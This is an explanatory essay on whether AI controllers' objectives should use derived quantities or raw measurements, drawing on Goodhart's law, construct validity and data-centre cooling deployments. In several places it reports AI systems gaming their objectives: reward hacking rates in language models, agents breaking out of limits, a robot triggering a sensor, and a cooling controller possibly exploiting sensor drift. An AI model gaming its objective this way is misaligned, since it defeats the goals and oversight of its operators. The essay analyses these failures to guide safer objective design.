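# Should AI objectives be specified over derived scientific quantities or raw measurements?

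## What derived quantities and raw measurements are, and how each can mislead

An automatic controller adjusts a machine or process to raise, lower or hold steady some number. Newer controllers learn by trial which actions improve the number, but a person still has to choose it. Suppose an engineer is installing a learning controller in the cooling plant of a large building. The engineer could set it to minimise a raw measurement, such as the electricity meter reading in kilowatt-hours, or to maximise a derived quantity, such as the amount of cooling per unit of electricity, which a computer calculates from water temperatures, flow rates and the meter reading. The controller can lower the meter reading by letting the building get hot. The ratio takes the cooling into account, but it depends on more instruments and on a formula, and it can be high even when the plant is making cooling that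 nobody needs.

The meter's figure is a raw measurement, meaning an instrument's reading with no processing beyond the instrument's own calibration. The efficiency ratio is a derived quantity, meaning a number computed from one or more measurements through a formula, a set of weights or a model. Whichever the engineer picks becomes the objective, the number that a controller, agent or institution has to raise, lower or hold at a target. Doctors also choose objectives when they adjust a dose, as do regulators, central bankers and researchers who train software agents on numerical rewards.

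Provisionally, the objective should be a derived quantity when no single instrument measures the goal and the formula has stayed accurate under the kind of optimization the controller will apply. If nobody has tested the formula that way, or if one of its inputs is easy to manipulate, a raw measurement with limits on the other readings is usually safer.

### Raw is a matter of degree

Every instrument relies on some theory. A mercury thermometer physically shows the height of a column of liquid, and anyone who reads a temperature from it is converting that height, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* credits to the philosopher Alisa Bokulich. The conversion assumes that mercury expands in a known way as it warms. In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell classed temperature as "derived" because people determine it through another magnitude, the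 volume of the mercury. He put density, which is mass divided by volume, in the same class. He kept the word "fundamental" for magnitudes such as length and weight, which people can measure without measuring anything else first. The encyclopedia's *Measurement in Science*, which recounts Campbell's scheme, also explains that experimenters avoid circular reasoning about mercury by checking the thermometer against a gas thermometer that does not rely on the same law of expansion.

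Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which produces coloured maps of brain activity, is far from a raw measurement. The scanner picks up radio signals from protons, algorithms turn those signals into estimates of blood oxygen, and researchers use further assumptions to infer electrical activity in small regions of the brain. Unobserved quantities, such as depth of unconsciousness or an economy's potential output, are further still from raw measurement, since no instrument reads them and people can only estimate them.

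Processing a measurement can make it better evidence. For example, a length measurement gets more accurate when a technician corrects it for the ruler's expansion in the heat. But each processing step adds an assumption that has to hold, and when the number is used as an objective rather than as evidence, that assumption has to keep holding while an AI optimizes the number.

### From the state of the world to the goal

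Some notation keeps the possible faults apart. Let *s* stand for the state of the world that matters, for instance the true temperature at every point in a tank of water. An instrument turns the state into a reading *o*, a formula *g* turns one or more readings into the objective, and the objective stands in for the goal *U*, which is how good the state really is for the people concerned:

> state *s* → reading *o* = *h*(*s*) + error → objective *g*(*o*) → stands in for goal *U*(*s*)

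The function *h* describes what the instrument responds to, which can leave out most of the state. For example, a thermometer beside the inlet responds only to the water there.

Averaging removes some measurement errors but not others. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a person's height as an example. If someone measures it many times with an unbiased ruler, the average approaches the true value. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their heights, men more often and by more, so the average of a thousand profiles is stable but too high. Even with the ruler, someone has to decide whether to include shoes and hair.

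The formula for a derived quantity can also have the wrong weights, leave out an input or contain a model that engineers fitted under other conditions. A raw objective carries the same risk because it too has a formula, which gives one instrument a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about using income to measure social and economic status. Setting status equal to income is already a model, and it gives the wrong status to a wealthy artist with a low income.

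The last link is the goal itself. People may never have written *U* down, and those concerned may disagree about it. The owner of the cooling plant wants low bills and comfortable tenants, but may never have said how to trade one off against the other.

### Whether the number measures what it should

Psychologists faced the problem of unobserved quantities early, because they wanted to measure attributes like anxiety but had no agreed standard to check a test against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test in that situation. A "construct" is an attribute that a researcher postulates and assumes is reflected in test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct, and no single comparison can establish it. In the paper's example, an imaginary test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms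 sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally reflect academic ambition. Other results strengthen the case for anxiety. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and it hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation.

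The thermometer went through the same process, and Cronbach and Meehl use it as their model of success. People began with a vague idea of hotness and only touch, a poor criterion, to judge it by. The mercury column agreed roughly with touch, and different observers agreed closely about the column. Relations that had looked irregular became regular, so that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why the column moved. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. A raw reading seems trustworthy because earlier generations validated the instrument, while a new derived index has usually had at most a few years of validation.

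Jacobs and Wallach applied this way of thinking to computational systems. They divide construct validity into seven aspects. Measurements should look plausible (face validity), cover the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else (content), agree with established measures of the same thing (convergent) and not track something unrelated (discriminant). They should also help predict related facts (predictive) and support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct (hypothesis). The seventh aspect, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using the measurements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends the framework to language models that grade other models' answers.

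One of Jacobs and Wallach's cases shows that a measure can mislead even when nobody games it. American health systems run programmes of extra care for patients with complex illnesses. The programmes are meant for people with the greatest needs, but many health systems choose patients with a model that predicts future costs of care. Cost reflects need, but it also reflects how easily patients can get to a doctor, and Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. One such model selected a group of patients that was 18 per cent Black, a smaller share than known gaps in health would suggest. The measure is invalid because *g*(*o*) departs from *U*(*s*) even before anyone has a reason to raise *g*(*o*).

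Derived scores can also be unreliable. Many American school districts rate teachers using a statistical model of their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, whose score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. A controller that optimized such a score would mostly be responding to noise.

### What changes when something pushes on the number

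A measure can pass all of these checks and still fail once somebody uses it for control. The best-known statement of this comes from Charles Goodhart, who worked as an economist at the Bank of England. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) describes how the Bank published Goodhart's estimate in 1970 of how much money people hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that interest rates alone could limit money growth. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation implied, though the equation for narrow money kept working. Goodhart attributes the growth largely to banks, now free to compete, offering much better interest on deposits, so that people held more of them. Goodhart also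 noticed that, across most developed countries in those years, the equation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

Goodhart made the remark in what he later called "a jocular footnote", written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. In the original wording, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) reproduces, a statistical regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such a regularity may be genuine and still depend on the institutions that were in place when the data were collected.

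Most people now know a blunter version of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that reformulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern a year later. This version is too strong as a general law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that a correlation in past data does not show that maximising the measure will maximise the goal, so the measure needs testing under the optimisation pressure it will face. It adds that not every measure turns harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse. The harm depends partly on how the measure's errors are distributed. In a simple model where the measure equals the goal plus an error, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*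 (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve, and real harm when extreme errors are common enough.

"Goodhart's law" covers several kinds of failure that need different fixes. Two are forms of proxy gaming, which means improving the measured objective while failing to improve, or harming, the goal behind it.

Measurement tampering is proxy gaming that changes a reading (*o* in the notation above) without the matching change in what it should measure (the relevant part of *s*). *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an AI system that manipulates several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. A simpler example, from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task.

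In formula exploitation, the readings are accurate, but the AI changes the inputs in a way that improves the formula's result without serving the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a network controller that increases the flow of data by breaking the limits on delay. The flow really does increase, so checking the instruments would not reveal the problem.

Estimator failure under control happens when a controller moves a system away from the conditions in which engineers fitted a model, making the model's estimates wrong. For example, engineers who cannot put a thermometer in the middle of a hot-water tank might estimate the core temperature as the surface reading minus 5 degrees, the gap they measured while a pump was stirring the water. If a controller then slows the pump to save power, the water settles into layers and the gap grows to 15 degrees. The estimate is now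 10 degrees too high, even though every instrument is working correctly. Goodhart's money equation broke down in much the same way, because the policy that relied on it also changed how the banks behaved. Estimator failure under control corresponds to what *Embedded Agency*, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, calls extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the correlation held.

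These kinds of failure can overlap. If a learning controller earns more reward whenever its estimate reads too high, it may learn to seek out the conditions that cause the error, and so exploit the failing estimator. AI researchers also use other names for these failures. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) lists "reward hacking", "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" for exploiting a badly specified objective, and "wireheading" or "reward tampering" for interfering with the channel that delivers the reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against combining the different mechanisms into a single rate.

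These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Better-guarded instruments help prevent tampering but don't correct a bad formula. If an estimator fails, engineers can refit it or keep the controller within the range where they tested the estimator. A measure that was invalid from the start needs replacing, regardless of who or what is optimising it. An analyst can check for this by looking at data from before anyone had a reason to influence the number.

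### Four thermometers and a two-part index

Suppose four thermometers in a tank of water all read 60 degrees, and a controller earns a higher score the warmer the tank appears to be. Warming one thermometer with a small heater beside it takes much less energy than heating the water, and raises its reading to 68 while the water stays at 60. If the objective is that single reading, the score rises by 8. If it is the average of the four, the score rises by 2, because (68 + 60 + 60 + 60) ÷ 4 = 62. If it is the median, the score does not change, because the median of four readings is the midpoint of the middle two, which are both still 60.

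| Objective | Heater on one thermometer | On two | On three | Whole tank 8 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading (from a heated thermometer) | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Average of four | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 |
| Median of four | 0 | +4 | +8 | +8 |

All three objectives respond fully when the whole tank is heated, and the two derived ones are harder to cheat. But a heater strong enough to add 32 degrees to one thermometer still raises the average by the full 8. One false reading, however extreme, can shift the median only within the range of the accurate readings, but two false readings can move it further. Neither formula helps if a single fault affects all four instruments, for example through the software that collects the readings. The median also fails to reveal real overheating in one corner of the tank, even by 8 degrees, so it is the wrong formula for an owner who wants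 no part of the tank to overheat.

Suppose the same tank supplies a building, and the objective is the average of two scores out of 100, one for temperature and one for cleanliness. Both scores start at 50. Raising the temperature score by one point takes the plant 1 unit of effort, and raising the cleanliness score by one point takes 3. The owner, if asked carefully, would count cleanliness as four times as important as temperature, so the goal is 0.2 × temperature + 0.8 × cleanliness.

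The controller can take 30 units of effort away from cleaning and spend them on heating. Cleanliness then falls by 10 points to 40, and temperature rises by 30 to 80. The index rises from 50 to 60, but the goal falls from 50 to 48. Every reading is accurate, and the controller doesn't have to put a heater beside any instrument. In general, the controller shifts effort to whichever part of the index has the larger weight relative to the effort needed to raise it by one point, here 0.5 ÷ 1 for temperature against 0.5 ÷ 3 for cleanliness.

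A controller with the cleanliness reading alone as its objective would have moved the same 30 units the other way, giving a cleanliness of 60, a temperature of 20 and a goal of 52. The raw measurement beats the index in this case, but it leaves the water nearly cold, and if the controller carried on it would stop heating altogether. An engineer who chose this objective would therefore want a constraint, a limit that the optimiser must stay within while it pursues the objective, such as a minimum temperature score. An index with the owner's real weights would also work, since it would equal the goal, but somebody would have to find out what those weights are.

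Combining the four thermometer readings made tampering harder because all four thermometers measured the same thing. The index became easier to exploit when its two parts were combined, because they measure different things and one is easier to change than the other. In many real derived quantities, combining measurements has both effects to some degree.

### Human optimisers as evidence

Much of what we know about objectives under pressure comes from people, companies and governments, who worked under numerical targets long before learning agents did. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) draws on such cases in its argument about machines. The inference is reasonable for the loophole itself, because whether there is an easy way to raise the score depends on the formula, how hard each input is to move, and who can reach the instruments. Shifting 30 units of effort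 from cleaning to heating raises the index by the same amount whether a plant manager or an algorithm does it.

The comparison with people is a weaker guide to how likely a given optimiser is to find and use the loophole, because some differences make this more likely and others less. A manager knows what the index is for, and may hold back out of conscience or fear of an auditor. An ordinary controller has no representation of the goal beyond its objective and constraints, so nothing else stops it from using any loophole it can. It may have fewer options, though. A program that sets valve positions cannot lobby for a different formula or bribe an inspector, as a company might. Learning agents also search over far more trials than people do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, more than half of them newly told by the scientists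 involved. Some concern agents that broke out of limits their developers had thought unbreakable.

Language models fall somewhere between the manager and the valve controller, because they can often describe the intended goal but may game the objective anyway. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests criminologists' theories of rule-breaking on language models, though it uses the theories only as sources of hypotheses and does not claim that machines are offenders. Training seems to matter a great deal. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that on one test of reward hacking with software tools, V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a variant that DeepSeek had tuned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. This result covers only one family of models on one test, but if the rate can differ more than twentyfold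 between related models, we should not expect to predict it from how firms behave.

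## Cooling plants: an efficiency ratio or metered energy

A data centre, which is a building full of computer servers, turns nearly all the electricity it buys into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Cooling typically accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of energy use in large data centres, according to Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Operators mostly judge how well they are doing by a derived quantity, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

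> PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A site that spent nothing on cooling, lighting or power distribution would have a PUE of 1, and lower is better. The Green Grid, an industry group, has promoted the ratio since 2007. Over the following years the global average fell from 2.5 to 1.59 in 2020, and some of the largest operators now get down to about 1.1, as Clement, Burdett and colleagues (2022) recount in *Is Hot IT a False Economy?*

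PUE is simple for a derived quantity. It is one electricity reading divided by another, with no fitted model and no weights to dispute. Dividing by the computing energy is useful because a busy data centre uses more electricity than a quiet one, and the ratio lets an operator compare the two.

### Google's change of objective

In 2016 Google used PUE as the objective for a machine-learning system in its own data centres. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how engineers trained a group of neural networks to predict average future PUE from the past readings of thousands of sensors, covering temperatures, power, pump speeds and settings. Two more groups of networks predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour, to check that the actions recommended to improve PUE would not break an operating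 limit. Human operators then carried out the recommendations.

In a live test the system cut cooling energy by 40 per cent, and cut what Evans and Gao call "PUE overhead" by 15 per cent. If overhead means the part of PUE above 1, a site with a PUE of 1.10 would drop to 1.085, and its total electricity use would fall by about 1.4 per cent. The same improvement can therefore be reported as 40, 15 or 1.4 per cent, depending on what it is a percentage of. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings companies report from AI cooling are not always comparable, and notes that the industry still cites Google's 40 per cent as its benchmark.

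Two years later Google let the system control the cooling directly, with a different objective. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a version in which the networks predict future energy consumption, and every five minutes the system picks the actions that minimise it within a set of safety constraints. The system discards low-confidence actions. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own list of limits, and operators can take back control at any time.

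Gasparik and colleagues give no reason for moving from PUE to energy, and still report results as a ratio, in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed). On that measure, the improvement over the old controls grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. This 2018 figure is not directly comparable with the 40 per cent from 2016, because the measures differ and Google had deliberately confined the autonomous system to a narrower range of settings. The lower figure therefore does not show that PUE was the better objective.

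It is not certain that these systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, in which a model forecasts the effect of each action and a search finds the best forecast. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), a team largely from DeepMind and Google, write in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that their reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a single controller as predictive control in its title and as reinforcement learning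 in its abstract. The label makes little difference to the choice of objective, because either kind of controller will exploit a loophole in the objective if its predictions reveal one.

### How PUE can improve while consumption grows

PUE has a loophole. The fans inside servers draw their power from the server, so PUE counts their electricity as computing energy. These fans speed up when the incoming air is warmer. If an operator lets the room get warmer, the cooling plant does less work and the server fans do more, which moves some of the energy used for cooling from overhead into the part of the total that PUE treats as useful.

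*How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, from the American government's ENERGY STAR energy-efficiency programme, gives the example of a densely packed data centre whose operator raises the temperature of the air entering the servers from 79°F to 84°F (26°C to 29°C), above the recommended range. Cooling energy falls by 10 per cent and equipment energy rises by 20 per cent. PUE improves, even though the site uses 8 per cent (80,000 kilowatt-hours) more energy overall.

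If cooling is the only overhead, these figures are enough to calculate the equipment and cooling energy. Since 80,000 is 8 per cent of the original total, that total was 1,000,000 kilowatt-hours. Let *E* be the equipment energy and *C* the cooling energy, so that *E* + *C* = 1,000,000 and 0.2*E* − 0.1*C* = 80,000. Solving gives *E* = 600,000 and *C* = 400,000.

| | At 79°F | At 84°F | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
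| Computing equipment (kWh) | 600,000 | 720,000 | +20% |
| Cooling (kWh) | 400,000 | 360,000 | −10% |
| Whole facility (kWh) | 1,000,000 | 1,080,000 | +8% |
| PUE | 1.67 | 1.50 | improves |

All the meters are accurate, so this is formula exploitation, not measurement tampering. But the table also shows that a raw measurement would not necessarily have helped. A controller minimising the cooling plant's own meter reading would have made the same move, because that reading fell by 40,000. Only the meter for the whole facility gives the right answer. Which machines the number covers matters more here than whether it is a ratio or a reading.

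The main meter is harder to learn from, though, because its reading varies with customers' demand for computing, which the cooling controller cannot affect. This variation can hide a saving of one or two per cent. Dividing by computing energy is one way to remove this variation. A safer way is to give the controller the computing workload as an input to its predictions, so that it compares actions at the same workload and is not rewarded when the servers waste power.

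How easily can the ratio mislead in practice? Suppose equipment energy rises by a fraction *a* while cooling energy falls by a fraction *b*. PUE improves in every such case. Total consumption grows if *aE* is greater than *bC*, and since *C* ÷ *E* is PUE − 1 when cooling is the only overhead, that means

> *a* > *b* × (PUE − 1)

At the example's starting PUE of 1.67, a 6.7 per cent rise in the equipment's energy use cancels out a 10 per cent cut in cooling energy. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, a 1 per cent rise is enough. The sites with the best ratios therefore have the least room for error, because their cooling energy is small relative to their server energy.

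The 20 per cent rise in ENERGY STAR's example is at the high end. Clement and colleagues built a wind tunnel and tested six configurations of ordinary business servers, released between 2012 and 2017, at inlet temperatures from 20°C to 30°C. The servers did the same amount of work at every temperature, but they generally drew 2 to 6 per cent more power at the hottest settings. Some fans ran 25 to 50 per cent faster, and because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, one running 50 per cent faster needs about 3.4 times the power. Clement and colleagues also cite data from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, that show a rise of up to 20 per cent, but this is for one class of server at the top of its permitted temperature range, compared with 20°C. One newer server in the wind tunnel, designed for warmer rooms, barely changed its fan speed.

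With a 6 per cent rise, the site in the example would use 36,000 kilowatt-hours more for computing and 40,000 less for cooling, a net saving of 4,000. Whether a real site saves energy also depends on its cooling equipment. Clement and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a London data centre and raised the temperature from about 22°C to 28°C. With water-based chillers, total energy use always fell. With direct-expansion units, which cool the air with refrigerant inside the air conditioner, the extra server energy cancelled the savings in many cases. They list PUE among the reasons operators run hotter.

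### Have deployed controllers done this?

No public account describes a deployed AI system lowering PUE by making the server fans do more of the cooling. Google's 2016 system had temperature limits, which would restrict this. But its published results cover cooling energy and PUE, and neither figure would show a rise in server energy, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it seems that this hasn't happened.

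Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a program that decides how much air a data centre's large supply fans push towards the servers. The program trains in a physics-based simulation of the building, where a bad decision cannot overheat real servers, and its reward depends on energy or water use. In a pilot that began in 2021, it cut supply-fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026).

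Reducing the supply air can make the servers' own fans work harder. In the wind tunnel, servers drew 2 to 4 per cent less power when the air pressure in front of them was well above the pressure behind, and slowing a supply fan reduces that difference. Meta's design limits the temperature rise and the pressure between the cold and hot sides of the servers, which should limit this effect. However, the 20 per cent saving is for the supply fans, and the post gives no figure for the server fans.

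Zhan and colleagues ran their controller on air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024, for more than 2,000 hours in total. They divided the energy of the air-cooling units by the energy of the servers, which is also the denominator of PUE, and report that this ratio improved by 14 to 21 per cent. They also published both parts of the ratio, so readers can check whether it improved because the servers used more power. In one room, measured over the same hours two days apart, the cooling units' power fell from 24.5 to 19.9 kilowatts and the servers' power fell from 555 to 549 kilowatts, so the improvement did not come from a larger denominator.

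The numerator is more of a concern because it leaves out the energy that chillers elsewhere in the building use to make cold water. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly wider. Zhan and colleagues knew that this takes energy, and their reward function penalizes opening the valves as well as fan speed and high temperatures, but the valve penalty has to be weighted correctly. The controller saved under 5 kilowatts in the room, so an extra 5 kilowatts at the chillers would have cancelled the saving without changing the reported ratio.

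Outsiders have less evidence about a newer deployment. FLUIX AI (2026), a company that sells cooling control, announced that its system had taken direct control of cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, and improved PUE by 6.6 per cent without breaching the site's service limits. Its reported energy saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day is modelled rather than metered. A reading from the site's main meter at comparable workloads would be better evidence than either number.

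### Why PUE has survived

The obvious way to fix PUE is to divide by the computing work done instead of the energy used to do it. According to Uptime Institute's *Is this the data center metric for the 2030s?* (2025), members at the early Green Grid meetings where PUE emerged also proposed measuring useful work per unit of energy and voted on several versions, but none came close to adoption. Equinix, a data-centre operator, defends PUE in *The Sustainability Stack* (2025). It acknowledges that the ratio ignores computing performance but points out that everyone defines performance differently. A search query, a bank transfer and an hour of training a neural network have no common unit of work, but the electricity they use can be metered in kilowatt-hours.

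So the industry has kept the ratio. In January 2026, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a new edition of the PUE standard, *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators*, which sets out how to measure, calculate and report it. A common method makes it harder for operators to make their figures look better by choosing where to put the meters, but it doesn't solve the problem with server fans as long as their energy counts as computing.

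Wierman's *Metrics Drive Progress. Are we focused on the right ones?* presents PUE alongside two ratios with the same denominator, one for carbon and one for water. If a site's servers drew 20 per cent more power while its water use stayed the same, its water ratio would improve by a sixth. The denominator also includes waste other than fan power. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) In Data Centers?* points to the energy that servers lose when they convert alternating current to direct current, which PUE also overlooks.

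### Metered energy with 83 constraints

BCOOLER, the system Luo and colleagues built, had an objective much closer to a raw measurement. DeepMind and Google developed it with Trane, a company that makes building controls, and tested it on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. A chiller plant cools water, pumps it to where it is needed, and releases the heat outdoors through cooling towers. Every five minutes, BCOOLER took in 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and pump flows. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

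Taken alone, this objective rewards not cooling, as would any objective based only on an electricity meter reading. A plant that switches off earns 0, and no running plant can score higher. PUE has the same defect, since a data centre with its cooling switched off would score close to a perfect 1 until the servers failed. Neither number measures whether the building is cool enough, so both objectives rely on the temperature limits to keep it that way.

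In BCOOLER's case there were 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. The constraints on settings are simple to enforce, because the program can discard any forbidden combination before trying it. The constraints on readings need a forecast. At each step BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the energy use and each of the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. It kept a combination only if

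> average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

The more the networks disagreed, the further the controller stayed from the limit. It normally chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy, again with a penalty for disagreement. About 5 per cent of the time, it tried a promising but uncertain option to learn more. If no combinations remained, control went back to the plant's existing rule-based program.

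The reward took one line to write, and most of the difficulty in specifying what the owner wanted was in the constraints. Luo and colleagues report that facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong but had never had to list every possible problem in advance. Some constraints on the first list contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the engineers discovered when they saw the old program taking actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. These mistakes were fairly easy to find because they made the controller stop or waste energy. A missing constraint is harder to spot because the controller just saves more energy, which looks like a good result.

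The engineers could have avoided hard limits by adding penalties to the reward, such as a fixed deduction for each degree too warm, but they found it very hard to get anyone to specify the values. Even with a raw objective, someone still had to decide how much comfort a lower bill is worth. The derived quantities had also moved from the objective into the constraints. One of the temperature limits, for example, was a formula of nested minimums and maximums over several measurements and values set by the facility manager.

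The old program had nearly always used the same settings, so forecasting networks trained on its records learned to ignore the settings and predict from the weather and the load. Their average error looked fine, but they were useless for choosing actions. Estimators in distillation columns have a related problem when they are used for control. The engineers caught the networks' failure by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as expected from the physics. Part of the fix was to train only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, even though there was about ten times as much data from the old program.

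### What the tests showed

BCOOLER and the old program ran each plant on alternate days for about three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after every handover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and broke the constraints on readings about as often as the old program did. This is better evidence than most companies offer for AI cooling, because the engineers had tuned the old program beforehand and it faced nearly the same weather. Matching hours by cooling load also accounts for the amount of cooling, which the reward leaves out, so a controller that saved energy by cooling less would have been compared with hours in which the old program also cooled less.

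Some of the saving came from BCOOLER often running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water for the chillers' heat-rejection side. This used more energy at the towers but saved a larger amount at the chillers. An objective based on the towers' energy alone would have discouraged this. A Google operator had noticed something similar in 2018, when the data-centre system used winter weather to make colder water than usual.

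But BCOOLER's meter also missed some of the energy used for cooling, because it covered the chiller plant but not the fans that blow air across the cold pipes inside the building. Warmer water from the plant saves energy at the chillers but can make those fans work harder, much as a warm data centre does to server fans. The reward would count the energy saved at the chillers but not the extra energy used by the fans.

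### Two thermometers that disagreed

One improvement that Luo and colleagues credit to BCOOLER depended on a faulty thermometer. Each chiller uses a sensor on the water leaving it to hold its set temperature. Another sensor, in the main supply pipe, measures the water on its way to the building, and the constraint required that sensor to read no higher than 45°F (about 7°C). The two sensors are close together and should roughly agree, but at times the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that read 43°F in the supply pipe.

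BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F. The supply-pipe sensor then read 45°F, exactly at the limit, and the chiller had less work to do. Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for miscalibration. That is right if the supply-pipe sensor was accurate, but the gap between the two thermometers doesn't show which one was wrong.

| Which sensor was accurate | True water temperature, chiller set to 45°F | True water temperature, chiller set to 47°F |
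|---|---|---|
| Supply pipe | 43°F | 45°F, at the limit |
| Neither, each 1°F out | 44°F | 46°F, 1°F too warm |
| Chiller | 45°F | 47°F, 2°F too warm |

In the top row, the old setting was overcooling the water, so BCOOLER's saving was real. In the bottom row, the old setting was exactly right, and BCOOLER broke the limit by 2°F while the only sensor used for the constraint showed full compliance. The sensors show the same pair of readings in all three rows, so BCOOLER could not distinguish the rows from those readings. It also had no incentive to do so, because the reward depended on energy use and the constraint on a sensor reading.

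Some indirect evidence supports the favourable interpretation. Luo and colleagues plot the two kinds of sensor against each other over time, and in one plot the readings jump when somebody recalibrated the chillers' sensors, which suggests that those sensors had drifted. The two kinds of sensor also sit in slightly different places, so a small gap between their readings could be real. None of this establishes which kind was right in the episode.

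Unlike the sensor faults that some researchers plant in simulations, this one came from ordinary drift. BCOOLER did not tamper with the sensor and only followed the one that the engineers had put in the constraint. Because the agent minimises energy, errors in that sensor matter more in one direction. If the sensor reads too high, the agent overcools the water, which wastes electricity but harms nobody. If it drifts downwards, the agent lets the water warm up to match, and each degree of drift appears in the results as an energy saving. The alternate-day test would not catch this, because the old program still relied on the chiller's sensor. Luo and colleagues ran no tests that would show how much of the 9 and 13 per cent savings came from such episodes.

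A technician with a reference thermometer could have settled the question in a few minutes. Without that check, the engineers could have applied the 45°F limit to whichever of the two sensors read higher. The chiller would then have stayed at 45°F, which is safe in every row of the table, but the plant would have lost the saving if the supply-pipe sensor was right. A third thermometer would reduce that loss, because the limit could apply to the median of the three readings, which tolerates one faulty sensor.

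## Distillation columns: estimated composition or measured temperature

The goal of a distillation column is a pure product, and temperature is only indirect evidence of purity, whereas in a cooling plant the owner cares about the temperature itself. The column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture whose components boil at different temperatures. A heater at the bottom boils the liquid, and the vapour rises through a stack of perforated plates, called trays, while liquid runs down over them. At each tray the vapour becomes richer in the component that boils more easily, and the liquid becomes richer in the other. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid is the product, and the rest, called reflux, flows back down the column. More boiling and more reflux make the products purer but use more energy.

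Composition is hard to measure quickly. The usual instrument, a gas chromatograph, typically has a delay of 10 to 20 minutes. In *Control of Kaibel Distillation Column by Estimated Compositions From Temperature Measurements*, Ghadrdan, Halvorsen and colleagues describe direct composition measurements as expensive and not very reliable, and temperature measurements as robust, fast and cheap.

Engineers can therefore either hold one tray at a constant temperature or estimate the composition from several readings and control the estimate. Holding the temperature works because a mixture of two liquids at a fixed pressure boils at a temperature that depends on its composition. The estimating program is called a "soft sensor", and using one for control is called "inferential control", which *Inferential control of processes* (Brosilow and Tong, 1978) helped to develop. In simulations from those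 years, an estimate based on temperature, reflux and steam flow controlled composition about as well as an instantaneous composition reading would have. Current soft sensors use similar inputs. For example, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) estimates the butane left in a column's bottom product from four temperatures, one pressure and two flow rates.

### A pressure change in a benzene column

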